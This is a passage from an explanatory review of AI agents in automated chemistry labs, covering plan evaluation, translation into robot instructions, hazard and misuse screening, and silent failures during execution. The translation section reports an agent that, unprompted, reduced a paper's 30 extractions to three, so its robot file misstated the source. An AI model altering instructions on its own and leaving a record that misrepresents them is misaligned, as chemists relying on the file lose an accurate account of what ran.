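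Even a precise success rate would not show how much the model's proposals and the chemists' choices each contributed. Three successes out of four might come from expert chemists choosing from a mediocre list or careless chemists choosing from an excellent one. To tell these apart, the laboratory would have had to run some proposals that no person had selected, such as a random draw from the top-ranked group, but it did not. The selection was also not blinded, because the chemists knew they were reading a model's proposals and no proposals written by people were mixed in.

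*Synthesizing like a chemist* (Sheng, Torrisi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of choosing the first experiments when optimising thin films. In one campaign, a language model drew on the literature to suggest them. A parallel campaign, with the same number of trials, started from Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the first experiments evenly over the range of each variable and uses no chemical knowledge. The films had to do well on several measures at once, so the researchers counted the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning films that could not be improved on one measure without getting worse on another. The campaign that began with the model's suggestions produced more of them, and the advantage lasted through the later rounds.

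This is good evidence that having a model read the literature can improve the choice of first experiments, at least in this campaign. But the alternative used no chemical knowledge, so a chemist who spent an afternoon reading might have beaten it too.

### Human and model recipes in the same furnace

Bassen, Bunstine and colleagues (2026), in *Human and LLM Collaboration for Accelerated Materials Synthesis and Discovery*, compared a language model directly with a chemist. Their targets were a family of layered metal oxides, some made before and others never reported. A chemist and the model each wrote a plan for making each target. The laboratory carried out each plan twice and examined the products by X-ray diffraction, which identifies crystals by how they scatter X-rays. If both plans failed, the chemist and the model each received the results and wrote another plan. The team also ran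 a second round to try to isolate any unidentified product.

| Target | Human plans succeeded | Model plans succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Known materials, round one | 83% ± 8 | 75% ± 9 |
| Unreported materials, round one | 17% ± 9 | 22% ± 10 |
| Known materials, round two | 79% ± 8 | 71% ± 9 |
| Unreported materials, round two | 22% ± 7 | 14% ± 6 |

Bassen and colleagues conclude that people and models perform similarly, but the data are also consistent with a large difference. The ± figures are standard errors, so the eight-point gap for known materials in round one has a standard error of about 12 points (√(8² + 9²)). The true gap could plausibly be anything from 32 points in the chemist's favour to 16 points in the model's. This range is probably too narrow, because two trials of the same plan tend to succeed or fail together.

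The gap seems to come from a single compound, a nickel oxide that needs a lot of oxygen to form. The model proposed a standard method, which failed. The chemist used a technique that the same research group had only recently developed, and the model may well have had no access to information about it.

The criteria for success were also loose. A known material counted if X-rays detected any of it, and for one compound both plans passed even though most of the product was something else. A previously unreported material counted if there was evidence of any new substance, even if it was not the target. One person wrote all the human plans, prompted the model, and helped make the samples and analyse the X-ray data, and the paper describes no blinding.

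It is unclear whether working together helped. The success rates for known materials fell slightly in round two, but this does not mean that the feedback did harm, because the round-two figures appear to pool both rounds and only the two hardest known targets were tried again. After seeing the results, the chemist and the model both succeeded with one of these targets and both failed with the other. A second attempt might have helped even without any exchange of results, and the study had no group that tried again without feedback.

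The paper credits the collaboration with discovering a new compound, Ba₃PtO₅. Its structure is outside the family the study targeted, but it is the missing member of a larger series that the paper proposes. The model's connection to this discovery is weak. In round one, both the human and the model plans for a different compound had produced unidentified signals, which prompted the group to try growing crystals. The crystals came from a human plan, and they formed because an ingredient unexpectedly reacted with the platinum container. A second new compound appeared after someone cleaned the container and left it standing. Neither plan predicted either discovery, and the people in the laboratory had to recognise that the unexpected crystals were worth examining.

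### How plans fail, and how the failures show

These two projects contain several kinds of planning failure, though they are too few to show how common each kind is.

Reviewers can catch an invented reference fairly easily by searching for it, but a real paper that does not support the claim is harder to catch because someone has to open it. During the TEMPO project, GPT-5.4 found a paper with a promising title but stopped relying on it because the abstract did not establish the point. If it had kept the citation, the finished proposal would have looked just as well supported. A reviewer can catch this kind of error by checking the few references the plan depends on most.

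Claims that something has never been done are even harder to check, because there is no reference to open. At one point GPT-5.4 rated the precedent for TEMPO in this type of reaction as weak, but it later found an older, direct example. Lam and co-workers had tried TEMPO in their original work on the reaction, where it only occasionally did better than oxygen, and Rzymkowski and colleagues found two later studies that used TEMPO or a close relative. Rzymkowski and colleagues therefore claim only that theirs is the first broad test of TEMPO in Chan–Lam coupling and the first report that it helps primary sulfonamides. Molecule.one searched a professional chemistry database to support this claim. People usually discover that an idea presented as new is already known through such a search or from a specialist who remembers the earlier work, and in this case one of the people consulted had done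 that work.

Some plans contain steps that cannot work. The model's recipe for the nickel oxide looked competent but failed in the furnace. Measuring the product can reveal this kind of failure, but only after the experiment has been run. Chemists can sometimes catch the problem earlier by checking the plan, as they tried to do with DMSO.

Vague plans cause a different problem. For one barium compound, the model offered several possible methods. The two people or teams running the trials chose different ones, and only one trial succeeded. The laboratory had tested two recipes once each, but anyone who saw only the scores would have concluded that a single recipe was unreliable. Disagreement between repeats is a reason to reread the plan, but it doesn't prove that the plan was vague. A human recipe for the same compound also gave one success and one failure, even though both trials followed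 the same steps.

A feasible plan can also compare the wrong things. GPT-5.4 planned to test a greener solvent, then calculated that the stock solutions would carry so much DMSO into each well that labeling the condition with that solvent's name would be misleading. Without that calculation, the reactions would have run with no instrument reporting a fault, and the results table would have attributed the effects of a mixture to one solvent.

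When a good idea never reaches the chemists, nothing shows that it was missed. GPT-5.4 both wrote and ranked the proposals, so a gap in its knowledge could keep an idea off the list or push it too far down for anyone to read. The TEMPO proposal nearly lost its most important ingredient in this way. A laboratory could estimate how many good proposals its system ranks too low by testing a small random sample of the low-ranked ones, but this would use scarce material on experiments that the ranking suggests are less promising.

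## Turning a plan into instructions a machine can run

Once chemists have approved a plan, software has to translate it into instructions for a particular machine. This is difficult because written procedures often leave out details, such as an amount or a container, that a trained reader can supply. Pagel, Jirasek and Cronin (2026), in *Verification and execution of the scientific literature via chemputation*, used language models to extract 717 procedures from ten papers and sort them by completeness. The software labelled 427 as ready to run, 89 as general templates and 201 as missing information. These counts are rough, because the labels were right for only about two-thirds of the 39 procedures the researchers checked by hand.

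### Why a good plan may not run

Some written instructions have no equivalent on a machine. A German procedure in the same study called for lifting the flask halfway out of its oil bath, which the robot could not do. "Dropwise" gives no speed, and "adjust the pH" relies on someone watching a meter. Other plans fail on practical details, such as calling for a vial that doesn't fit the robot's rack, giving the amount of a powder in microlitres, or adding the solvent before a solid that should go in first. A chemist at the bench would sort these out without much thought, but software has to guess, prompt the user or stop.

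Pagel and colleagues' agent often guessed, for example by lowering the bath from 65 °C to 50 °C instead of lifting the flask, and by taking "dropwise" to mean over ten minutes. The researchers consider most of these guesses chemically reasonable. In a bolder one, the agent changed a paper's 30 solvent extractions to three without being told to. Thirty was probably a misprint. The reaction failed, but it also failed when a chemist followed the published text closely, so the change was probably not the cause. Still, anyone who read only the robot's file would think the paper had said three.

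### Formal languages and fixed formats

Writing procedures in a language where each term has a single meaning can reduce guessing. Mehr (2020) presented XDL, a chemical description language that represents a synthesis as a sequence of operations in abstract vessels. Other software then matches those vessels to the flasks and pumps of a particular robot, so the same file can run on different machines. The Cronin Group, the Glasgow laboratory that developed XDL, says that in the original system a chemist checked the code for errors before the robot ran it.

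Other laboratories have the model fill in a structured form. In *Quantitative control and recording of materials-synthesis processes using an automated experimentation platform* (2026), an agent writes an "experimental flow" that lists the devices, order of operations, settings, waiting times and measurement conditions. The flow is an intermediate step between the researcher's request and the control code, and the laboratory saves validated flows for reuse. A chemist can read the flow much more easily than a robot's program.

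A form's schema is the set of rules for what it must contain. *Schema-Bound LLM Control of Scientific Instrumentation through Model Context Protocol Skills* (2026) describes a system in which the schema fixes the name, type, unit and permitted range of every input. The server refuses a request with an unknown field or an out-of-range number before anything reaches the instrument. The paper calls this "bounded execution" and distinguishes it from safety. A schema that allows heating to 100 °C will accept 80 °C whatever is in the vial, so a separate check is needed to determine whether that temperature is dangerous.

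In work reported in February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks used a schema in the same way when they connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They wanted to lower the cost of making proteins without living cells. GPT-5 designed the experiments, the schema check confirmed that each design was fully specified, and Ginkgo's software turned the designs that passed into instructions for the instruments. People mostly prepared, loaded and unloaded materials. The project cut the cost per gram of protein by 40%, but that figure is for the whole loop and doesn't show how much the check contributed.

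Real equipment can still expose problems that a schema misses. *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* (2026) describes an agent that wrote schema-bound recipes for a coating machine. Its supplement lists the forms of input that failed and, separately, the defects found during the phase that used the vacuum chamber. One author owns the company that sells the control software, so the paper deserves credit for listing these problems.

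### Simulation and a second model

Pagel and colleagues automated much of the checking that a chemist used to do on XDL code. First, a parser, which is ordinary software, lists every grammatical error, undefined unit, and missing reagent or piece of equipment. A second language model, the critic, then compares the code with the original text and looks for missing or misplaced steps. Finally, a simulation of the actual robot runs the procedure and rejects settings outside the robot's range, such as an impossible stirring speed. Any errors go back to the translating model, which can make up to six attempts.

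Of 150 randomly chosen procedures, 149 ended up as grammatical XDL and 142 passed all three checks. A laboratory that checked only the grammar would have accepted seven procedures that the critic or the simulation rejected.

Passing all three checks doesn't prove that a translation is right. The translator and the critic both ran on GPT-4o, so they may have misread the same sentence in the same way. The researchers compared eight translations with the source texts by hand and found that leaving out the critic made the results worse. This is better evidence for the critic than the pass rate is, though eight is a small sample.

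The agent also had access to reference material: earlier translations, notes on ambiguous phrases and data on chemicals. With all of this material, 70 of 75 procedures passed every check, compared with 64 with none of it. The difference is in the expected direction, but a gap of six procedures could be due to chance.

Six translated procedures ran on two kinds of robot, and all but the one with the 30 extractions gave the expected product. These tests support the translations, but they cover only six of the hundreds of procedures the software processed.

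### AutoLabs: from a conversation to a robot file

*AutoLabs* (Panapitiya, Saldanha and colleagues, 2025) measured translation errors in more detail than most published work. The AutoLabs system turns an ordinary-language request into a file for the Big Kahuna, a commercial robot that dispenses liquids and powders. The user talks only to a supervisor agent, which passes work to five others. Each has one job: clarifying the request, calculating amounts, assigning chemicals to vials, adding steps such as heating and stirring, or writing the final list in a set format.

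A self-checking agent then reviews the list. The researchers added it because the model tended to stop following its original instructions in long conversations, and they built two versions. The guided version runs seven checks, such as whether solids are in milligrams and liquids in microlitres, or whether heating steps allow enough time. The unguided version checks the whole procedure and conversation for any mistake, and can revise the list up to five times.

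Ordinary code, not a language model, converts the checked list into the robot's file format, and the researchers found this conversion perfectly accurate. But the code and the calculation tools still rely on a language model for molecular weights and densities. If the model supplies a wrong density, the software will calculate the wrong volume without showing an error message.

The researchers wrote five test requests and a correct procedure for each:

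1. Eight calibration samples of one compound in one solvent.
2. A set of electrolyte solutions with three salts and varying amounts of an additive.
3. A reaction with eight different partners at three concentrations, each in duplicate, on one plate.
4. A set of reactions followed by dilution into a second plate.
5. A similar set of reactions stopped at six different times.

Three scores compare the agent's procedure with the correct one. The first, F1, measures how well the steps match. Precision (*P*) is the share of the agent's steps that appear in the correct procedure, recall (*R*) is the share of the correct steps that the agent included, and F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). If the correct procedure has 20 steps and the agent writes 22, of which 18 match, precision is 0.82, recall is 0.90 and F1 is 0.86. A step matches if it has the right action, the right chemical or setting, and the right plate.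 The amount doesn't affect the score, so a step that adds ten times too much of the right chemical can still match.

A second score, the normalised root-mean-square error, covers the amounts:

nRMSE = √(mean of (*x*_agent − *x*_correct)²) / (largest *x*_correct − smallest *x*_correct)

Here *x* is the amount of one chemical in one vial, and zero is a perfect score. Because the score is an average, it can be low even when one amount is seriously wrong. If 99 out of 100 amounts are exact and the last is wrong by 30% of the range, the score is 0.03, about the same as the best version of AutoLabs.

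The last score measures whether the steps come in the same order as in the reference procedure. In the third task it averaged 0.61 out of 1, because AutoLabs added water and ammonia last and the reference added them first. Both orders were chemically valid, and the score rose to 0.93 when the researchers changed the reference. A low score may therefore mean only that the agent found another acceptable way to do the work.

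### What each part of AutoLabs contributed

Panapitiya and colleagues ran 20 versions of the system ten times each, adding or removing components. The choice of model had the largest effect. They compared GPT-4o with o3-mini, a reasoning model (one trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers).

| Component | Effect on the steps (F1) | Effect on the amounts (nRMSE) |
|---|---|---|
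| Reasoning model throughout, not GPT-4o | With one agent, rose from 0.785 to 0.814 | Error fell by 75% with one agent and 83% with several |
| Guided self-checks | Usually improved | Less help than unguided checks when the agents ran on GPT-4o |
| Unguided self-checks | Less help than guided checks | Error fell by 37% for a single GPT-4o agent and by over half for the rest |
| Calculation tools | Not the main target | Helped in tasks 4 and 5, hurt in task 3 |
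| Several agents, not one | Mixed | Usually better |

Unguided checking always used the reasoning model, so agents that ran on GPT-4o benefited partly from having a stronger model read their work. But the error also fell by more than half for agents that already used the reasoning model. Those comparisons added calculation tools too, though the agents rarely called them, so most of that improvement probably came from rereading.

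In one task, the tools made the result worse because the agent left out a detail. To find the concentration of a 28% ammonia solution, it had to give the tool the full name, "28% ammonia", but it gave only "ammonia", and the tool returned the wrong concentration. The request was in the correct format, and the arithmetic that followed was sound.

AutoLabs also compares one agent with several on the same laboratory tasks, which the chemistry benchmarks did not do. With reasoning models, tools and guided checks, the version with several agents made the smallest errors in amounts, while the single agent had the best F1, at 0.87. Splitting the work helped with the calculations but didn't improve the procedure in every respect.

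Human input did not always improve the procedures. Three data scientists and software engineers answered the agent's questions but did not correct it, and on the easier tasks the resulting procedures were worse than those the system produced alone. An automation expert improved most results but missed several errors, including settings assigned to the wrong plate and omitted stirring commands. The study included only one such expert, so it can't show how often a typical reviewer would miss such errors.

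All of these scores compare one written procedure with another, so they do not show whether a reaction would have worked. The models tested are also well behind those available in late 2026. Newer ones would probably make fewer calculation errors, but this test can't be used to tell whether they would still leave out the stirring.

### Separating conversation from execution

An agent that can discuss an experiment and start it in the same conversation may act on a half-finished idea. In *Talk Freely, Execute Strictly*, Strickland, Vijeta and colleagues (2026) propose strictly separating discussion from execution. The language model has "conversational authority", which lets it interpret the request, suggest actions and ask questions. A separate software layer has "execution authority" and runs an action only if the complete action passes a check against a schema.

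The proposal works only if the schema cannot be bypassed. Strickland and colleagues distinguish systems that merely describe their tools with schemas from systems in which passing the schema is the only way to run anything. Among laboratory agents, one for an atomic force microscope directly runs whatever Python code the language model writes, while one for a thin-film reactor can only submit a structured request, which other software translates.

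Checking requests one at a time also misses errors between steps. Suppose an agent dispenses samples into plate 1 and then heats plate 2. Both commands are valid, but the samples never get heated. Strickland and colleagues describe a computational example where one step trains a model on certain properties and a later step uses it to predict different ones. They want the software to check the whole sequence before it starts, including what each step needs from earlier steps. Such a check could have caught some of the wrong-plate settings that AutoLabs' expert overlooked.

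A complete, fixed request also makes an approval gate more useful, because the chemist approves the exact action that will run rather than a description of it in a chat. The laboratory can also keep the same request as its record.

The main drawback is that the system can run only operations that someone has already defined, and definitions are most likely to be missing in new research. Users may also tire of answering questions before every run. Strickland and colleagues had not yet measured either problem in a working system. Their design is for computational work, and they based its requirements on interviews with 18 industrial experts. Most of the authors work for the software company Intellegens, which found the interviewees among its own customers.

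### One dilution and three mistakes

An invented example shows how these checks differ. A chemist has a caffeine stock solution at 10 millimoles per litre and wants 1 millilitre at 0.5 millimoles per litre. This takes 50 microlitres of stock (0.5 × 1,000 / 10) and 950 microlitres of water.

Suppose the model writes 50 millilitres instead of 50 microlitres. The robot's pipette holds only 1 millilitre, so a schema with a volume limit would reject the request.

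Now suppose the model reads the stock's strength as 10 milligrams per millilitre. Caffeine weighs about 194 grams per mole, so the target is 0.097 milligrams per millilitre, and the model specifies 9.7 microlitres of stock and 990.3 microlitres of water. The units are correct, the pipette can deliver both volumes, and the total is exactly 1 millilitre. But the solution contains 0.097 millimoles per litre, about a fifth of the intended strength.

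In the last case the instructions are right, but someone has filled the bottle with stock of the wrong strength.

| Check | 50 ml written for 50 µl | Stock strength misread | Bottle wrongly filled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema with volume limits | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Simulation of pipette and vial | Catches it | Misses it | Misses it |
| Second model comparing instructions with plan | Probably catches it | Catches it if it redoes the calculation | Misses it |
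| Program that recalculates from the stock record | Catches it | Catches it | Misses it |
| Measuring the finished solution | Not reached | Catches it, after the run | Catches it, after the run |

The misread stock is the most troublesome of the three for a translation system because the instructions are wrong but look correct. AutoLabs made a very similar error on one request, where the versions without a reasoning model treated a stock containing 1% of an additive as the pure additive. A program that recalculates the final concentration would catch both errors, provided it takes the stock's strength from the laboratory's records and not from the model.

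### Valid instructions and sensible ones

An instruction is valid if the machine can carry it out, and chemically sensible if carrying it out would serve the experiment's purpose. *El Agente Gráfico* (2026) makes a similar distinction using three terms. Structural validity means the work fits the declared schema, procedural verifiability means someone can check what ran against the protocol, and scientific validity means the evidence answers the research question. Software can largely handle the first two, but the third requires knowledge of the subject.

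In an example from Pagel and colleagues, the agent had to translate a procedure without its reference data. The procedure called for refluxing a methanol solution, which means boiling it while the vapour condenses and runs back into the flask. Methanol boils at about 65 °C, but the agent set too high a temperature. The procedure still passed validation in simulation because the heater could reach that temperature. A check against a table of boiling points would have caught the mistake, but someone would have had to think of adding it.

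*Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) reviews an experiment that measured the two abilities separately. It used atomic layer deposition, which grows a thin film by exposing a surface to two chemicals in turn. Some requests named the chemicals, so the model only had to find the right reactor channels and set the number of cycles. Others named only the film, such as alumina, so the model also had to work out which available chemicals would produce it. Each model received a description of the reactor, and the researchers scored its commands against the correct ones.

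Nine models averaged 0.96 out of 1 when the request named the chemicals and 0.82 when it named only the film. On the film-only requests, o3 scored highest at 0.96, GPT-5 scored 0.93, and GPT-3.5, the oldest model, scored 0.39. Excluding GPT-3.5 raises the average on these requests to 0.87. The models did worse on processes that appear rarely in the literature and on counter-intuitive chemistry, such as using a common oxidant to grow a pure metal.

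These scores come from models from 2025 or earlier, and current models may well have narrowed the gap. The type of error still matters, because a command that selects the wrong channel can be valid. The reactor would then grow the wrong film, or none, and record a normal run.

Instructions can also change from one run to the next. In a related test with a simulated reactor, an agent tried to find the shortest exposure times that still gave full growth. It nearly always reported success, and the growth was close to the target, but its chosen times varied considerably across ten runs, even from the same starting point. A laboratory that wants to repeat an experiment should therefore save and rerun the accepted instructions instead of asking the model for a new set.

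### Google's furnace recipes

A recipe that is sensible in general may not suit a particular furnace. Schmidgall (2026), in *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, describes how Google connected its research agent, Co-Scientist, to a semi-automated furnace that grows materials from vapour. The agent adapted recipes to the laboratory's equipment within minutes, and three single-layer semiconductors grew at the first attempt.

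The materials formed, which is good evidence that the recipes were chemically sensible as well as valid. But all three materials are well studied and have many published recipes, and the deposition models also did best on processes of this kind. According to TechFeed's Japanese summary of the project, people led the materials work, whereas the computer science work was fully autonomous.

A harder task took much more human help. Google researchers wanted a safer way to make a MXene, one of a family of very thin layered materials that chemists usually produce by hazardous etching. The agent's recipe went through 25 rounds of human feedback before the furnace produced a layered material similar to the target. The researchers have not yet confirmed the material's atomic structure.

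## Checking an experiment for danger before it runs

Google's search for a safer MXene recipe began with a hazard chemists already knew. An agent can also propose an experiment whose dangers nobody has considered, and most checks on machine instructions will miss those dangers. Before an experiment runs, someone needs to ask whether it could hurt a person in the laboratory or serve a harmful purpose.

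The risk of an accident and the risk of misuse need separate checks. A well-equipped laboratory could make a harmful compound without injuring any of its staff, and a legitimate drug project could start a fire. The risk of an accident depends on amounts, temperatures and equipment, most of which appear in the robot's instructions. The instructions rarely show who wants the product or why, and the risk of misuse depends on both.

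### What permission checks leave out

The software refused 12 requests in the Toronto dye experiment. Eight were duplicates, such as a sample already in the queue, and the other four came when the instrument was unavailable or the agent lacked permission to act. Liu and colleagues describe their checks as "operational rather than chemical", meaning they control what reaches the instrument but do not assess whether the experiment is hazardous.

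*La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes stricter checks on a robot that runs reactions in a continuous flow. The software compares each request with the robot's current state and limits, and rejects any that don't fit. A technician on site must also certify the layout of the vials before any chemistry begins. This can catch a vial in the wrong position, which software working only from its records would miss. But checking the layout does not involve judging what will happen when the contents mix.

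A simple calculation shows how a valid request can be dangerous. If no heat escapes, a reaction warms its own mixture by

Δ*T* = *qc* / *s*

where *q* is the heat released per mole, *c* is the concentration and *s* is the heat needed to warm one litre by one degree. Take an invented reaction that releases 200 kilojoules per mole, in a solvent that needs 1.8 kilojoules per litre per degree. At 0.01 moles per litre, the concentration of starting material in the Toronto wells, the mixture warms by about 1 °C. At 1 mole per litre it warms by 111 °C. If the robot starts that reaction at 40 °C, the mixture could approach 150 °C, well above the boiling point of many common solvents.

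Both requests could pass a schema, which limits the temperature that the agent asks for and not the temperature that the reaction reaches.

A laboratory could add this formula to its validator and refuse any experiment with a large Δ*T*. But someone would have to supply *q*, which may not have been measured for a new reaction. The formula also covers only the intended reaction. If the heat from that reaction makes the product or the solvent decompose, the decomposition can release more heat and raise the temperature further than calculated.

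### Hazards that the literature does not describe

An agent with a search tool can quickly look up known hazards. This is useful for common chemicals but works less well in research. Stuart (2023), in *Mining the Chemical Literature to Support Lab Risk Assessments*, points out that laboratory work is often new and that the papers chemists use to develop procedures describe its risks poorly. Agents plan from many of the same papers, so if a published method leaves out that the mixture foamed over on the first attempt, an agent can copy it accurately and still have no warning to pass on.

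The National Academies' *Prudent Practices in the Laboratory* (2011) notes that most institutional safety plans give only general procedures, so anyone planning an experiment needs other sources on the substances involved. Many laboratories also require a written record of the specific hazards and how the experimenter will control them. An agent could draft that record, but a fluent, complete-looking form may persuade a busy supervisor that someone has thought the experiment through, even if no one has.

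Universities commonly rely on caution and a named person's approval for compounds that nobody has made before. The Hong Kong University of Science and Technology's procedure, *Novel Chemicals with Unknown Hazard*, tells researchers to presume that a new material is hazardous until experiments rule out the foreseeable dangers, and to treat a derivative as at least as hazardous as its parent compound. Vanderbilt University's *Novel Chemicals with Unknown Hazards* (2023) requires advance approval from the head of the research group or the laboratory's designated safety person.

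Software could apply part of this policy, for example by searching a database for each product and sending any unknown one to a person. This would be a sound use of a validator because the program only has to check whether the laboratory has a record of the compound, without judging whether it is dangerous. But in a screen of thousands of new combinations, nearly every product might be unknown, and one person could not study each one. The supervisor would probably have to approve whole families of compounds, then look for the members most likely to behave differently from the rest.

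### Testing whether a model recognises hazards

A model that does well on written questions about laboratory safety may still miss a hazard in front of it. According to *LABSHIELD* (2026), early safety benchmarks mostly used text or symbols and measured whether a model's answers followed a policy. Laboratories add hazards that are hard to see, such as transparent glassware, and mistakes that nobody can undo. *LABSHIELD* therefore tests models that handle images as well as text, from the viewpoint of whoever is carrying out the work. It measures both whether the model recognises a hazard and whether it then makes a safe decision, at several levels of risk.

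An agent's ability to recognize a hazard and its ability to decide what to do about it can fail separately. For example, an agent might correctly say that a beaker is too close to the edge of a bench, then tell the robot arm to reach past it. The agent would still get full marks if it were graded only on its description.

The benchmark also differs from research on detecting anomalies after they occur and warning a person. A warning that comes too late to prevent an accident, such as a beaker falling, mainly helps with the clean-up.

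Another approach is to have a dedicated agent assess safety. Liu and colleagues suggest connecting their system to El Agente Seguro, a chemical safety agent that Kang, Leong and colleagues released in June 2026, so that it would assess hazards before a chemist approves the limits of a campaign. This timing is sensible because the chemist could still change the plan easily. But the Toronto experiment did not use El Agente Seguro, so its results don't show whether the safety agent works. Six of the eight people who wrote the Toronto paper also worked on El Agente Seguro, so their suggestion is not an independent endorsement.

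Anyone judging an agent of this kind should ask for its missed hazards separately from its overall accuracy. Imagine 1,000 proposed experiments, of which 20 are dangerous. An agent that flags 90% of the dangerous ones and 5% of the harmless ones produces this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous (20) | 18 | 2 |
| Harmless (980) | 49 | 931 |

The agent is right about 949 of the 1,000 experiments, an accuracy of 94.9%. A program that never flagged anything would be right about 980, an accuracy of 98%. The agent is more useful, but it would rank lower on accuracy alone.

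The table also shows that nearly three-quarters of the agent's 67 flags are false alarms, which may tempt a reviewer to approve the remaining flagged plans without checking them carefully. The two dangerous experiments the agent missed are among 931 harmless ones, so a reviewer who reads only the flagged plans will never see them. A laboratory could have a chemist read a random sample of the unflagged plans, but a sample of 50 would have only about a 10% chance of including either dangerous one.

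### Physical safeguards

Some hazards will get past every review, so a laboratory also needs protection that works when the plan is wrong. *Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (2024), later published in *Nature Reviews Chemistry*, compares these laboratories with other autonomous technologies, such as self-driving cars, and considers accidents from near misses to catastrophic failures. The comparison is useful but limited, because a carmaker can learn from millions of trips on broadly similar roads, whereas a research laboratory may run a particular reaction only once.

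Some physical safeguards contain harm. Ventilated enclosures carry vapours away from people, shields stop fragments, and relief valves release pressure before a vessel bursts. Other safeguards interrupt the work, such as interlocks, which prevent an action unless a condition is met. An interlock can stop a furnace from heating while its door is open, for example. A temperature cut-out switches off a heater at a fixed limit, regardless of the control software's commands. It protects best when it has its own sensor, because a fault in a shared thermometer would affect both the cut-out and the software.

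Liu and colleagues leave the safety interlocks under the laboratory's control, not the agent's. They group the *Nature Reviews Chemistry* article, El Agente Seguro and *Safe-SDL* (Zhang, Que and colleagues, 2026) as work that emphasises safety in self-driving laboratories. The themes of this work include interlocks, human oversight and records of each action.

An emergency stop in software may not halt a reaction that is already under way. The one in Toronto blocks further submissions and keeps the agent from resuming the campaign until a person releases the stop. That suits an instrument that measures finished samples, but it would not cool an overheating reaction. Nobody used the stop during the campaign, and Liu and colleagues have not tested whether a dangerous condition, defined in advance, would pause the work and bring in a person.

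Such tests matter more when a system runs unattended for long periods. In Toronto, the agent worked for up to 8 hours and 27 minutes without a message from the researcher, and submitted 13 samples during that longest interval. Somebody may have been in the room, but the agent didn't need them there to keep working. A robot can keep people away from a reaction while it runs, but they still have to load the chemicals, clear up spills and empty the waste.

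Working with tiny amounts is another strong safeguard. Each Toronto reaction had a volume of 0.2 millilitres and contained about 0.2 milligrams of the starting amine. Even a reaction that goes wrong can release only a limited amount of heat or vapour at this scale. The protection disappears when a successful reaction is scaled up to a flask.

### Scale, waste and the judgement of a trained person

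A reaction that stayed cool in a small vessel may overheat in a larger one, even if every concentration and temperature in the instructions is the same. This is partly because volume grows faster than surface area. If a chemist increases the volume of a mixture a hundredfold and keeps its shape, the surface area grows only about 22-fold (100^⅔), so each square centimetre has to carry away 4.6 times as much heat.

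*Communicating Safety Information* (2022), from the American Chemical Society's health and safety division (DCHAS), describes an accident at Texas Tech University. Student researchers were studying new, potentially unstable materials and increased the amount they made a hundredfold so that all their tests could use one batch. They did not assess how the larger amount affected safety. The US Chemical Safety Board found that nobody had completed a formal hazard evaluation or planned for the worst case. One student had asked other students for advice, and no policy prompted a conversation with the supervisor.

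No language model was involved, but one could plausibly take the place of the other students. An agent is always available and answers confidently, and it has no responsibility for the laboratory. Even a validator with no chemistry built into it could have helped by blocking any increase above a set factor until the supervisor approved it, though the supervisor would still have had to know what to look for.

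The American Chemical Society's *Identifying and Evaluating Hazards in Research Laboratories*, written after recommendations from the same board, describes ways for researchers to assess hazards and stresses the value of input from people with different experience. A technician who has cleaned up after a similar reaction may know something that was never published and so isn't in any model's training data.

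A trained reviewer has to judge some risks that lie outside the individual experiment. A robot may run 96 harmless reactions and empty them all into one waste bottle, where the leftovers can react with each other. A plan that is safe while the stirrer is running may be unsafe if the stirrer stops overnight. The reviewer also has to know whether the ventilation is working that day and who else is using the room.

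The reviewer must also check whether the chemicals are compatible, as the chemists did when they ruled out DMSO in the Chan–Lam project. OpenAI doesn't say whether the chemists were worried about an accident or only about spoiled results.

### Screening for harmful purposes

Coscientist was one of the first of these systems, and in 2023 its developers tested how it responded to harmful requests and proposed measures to prevent misuse. Besides information, a person needs materials, equipment and practical skill to make a chemical. An agent connected to a laboratory can supply some of these, so controlling what the model may write is not enough to prevent misuse.

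A separate agent between the user and the model can screen requests. Nanowerk (2025) describes SciGuard, which considers the user's apparent intent, then consults guidelines, chemical safety databases and regulations before deciding whether to allow an answer. SciGuard doesn't change the underlying model, so the model need not become less useful for ordinary chemistry.

Safety checks need to consider intent, because preventing misuse can conflict with preventing accidents. A chemist assessing an experiment has to ask what could make it toxic or explosive. A filter that blocked those words would prevent some misuse but make accidents more likely. SciGuard's approach suits this problem better than a list of forbidden terms, but intent is still hard to judge because a short request often gives little evidence of why someone made it.

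In 2026, OpenAI described several safeguards around its work with Molecule.one. The companies chose a legitimate problem in medicinal chemistry, and the experiments included no requests to design harmful compounds. The model had undergone relevant evaluations with the UK AI Security Institute, and OpenAI designed the system to refuse requests aimed at harmful uses. Chemists chose which proposals to test in the laboratory and reviewed the experimental plans, and people kept control of the physical equipment.

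A refusal can stop a request before it produces a plan. A chemist reading a plan can ask what the product is for, even if the original request looked harmless. If both checks fail, control of the equipment still matters because the plan can't be carried out without equipment. Choosing proposals and approving plans are less independent checks than they appear if the same few chemists do both.

Because the project's purpose was legitimate from the start, a smooth run doesn't show how often the model or the chemists would have stopped a harmful proposal. OpenAI also cautions against treating the chemistry results as evidence that the system could help with harmful work, which the project did not test. Measuring the safeguards would require a separate evaluation with harmful requests and no physical experiments. Its detailed results might be unsafe to publish, so outside readers may have to rely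 on an evaluator who has seen them.

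## Running the experiment and noticing failures

An experiment with safe chemistry and correct instructions can still go wrong at the bench. Bottles run out, pipettes pick up air, robot arms hit things, and instruments drift (their readings change slowly even though the samples do not). The software's record of the bench can also be wrong, for example when a plate recorded as open still has its lid on. *Towards Human-Led, Agent-Driven Autonomous Laboratories for the Life Sciences* (2026) lists silent failures, drift, contamination and sample mix-ups among the persistent problems of automated biology, and chemistry has them too.

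A robot detects these problems only if its sensors can measure them.

### How failures look in the data

Suppose a robot has to add 40 microlitres of base to each of 48 wells, or 1,920 microlitres in all. The bottle holds 1,800 microlitres, and the pipette can't reach the last 100. But someone has recorded the bottle as holding 2,000, so the software's volume check passes. The robot fills 42 wells, half-fills the next one and dispenses air into the last five. Unless the robot can sense liquid, its log will list 48 successful transfers.

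The results then show six low yields in a row. If the plan randomised the reaction conditions across the plate, a reader would probably suspect a problem with the bottle. But if the last six wells all contain the same catalyst, the catalyst will seem to be the cause, and an optimiser may avoid it for the rest of the campaign.

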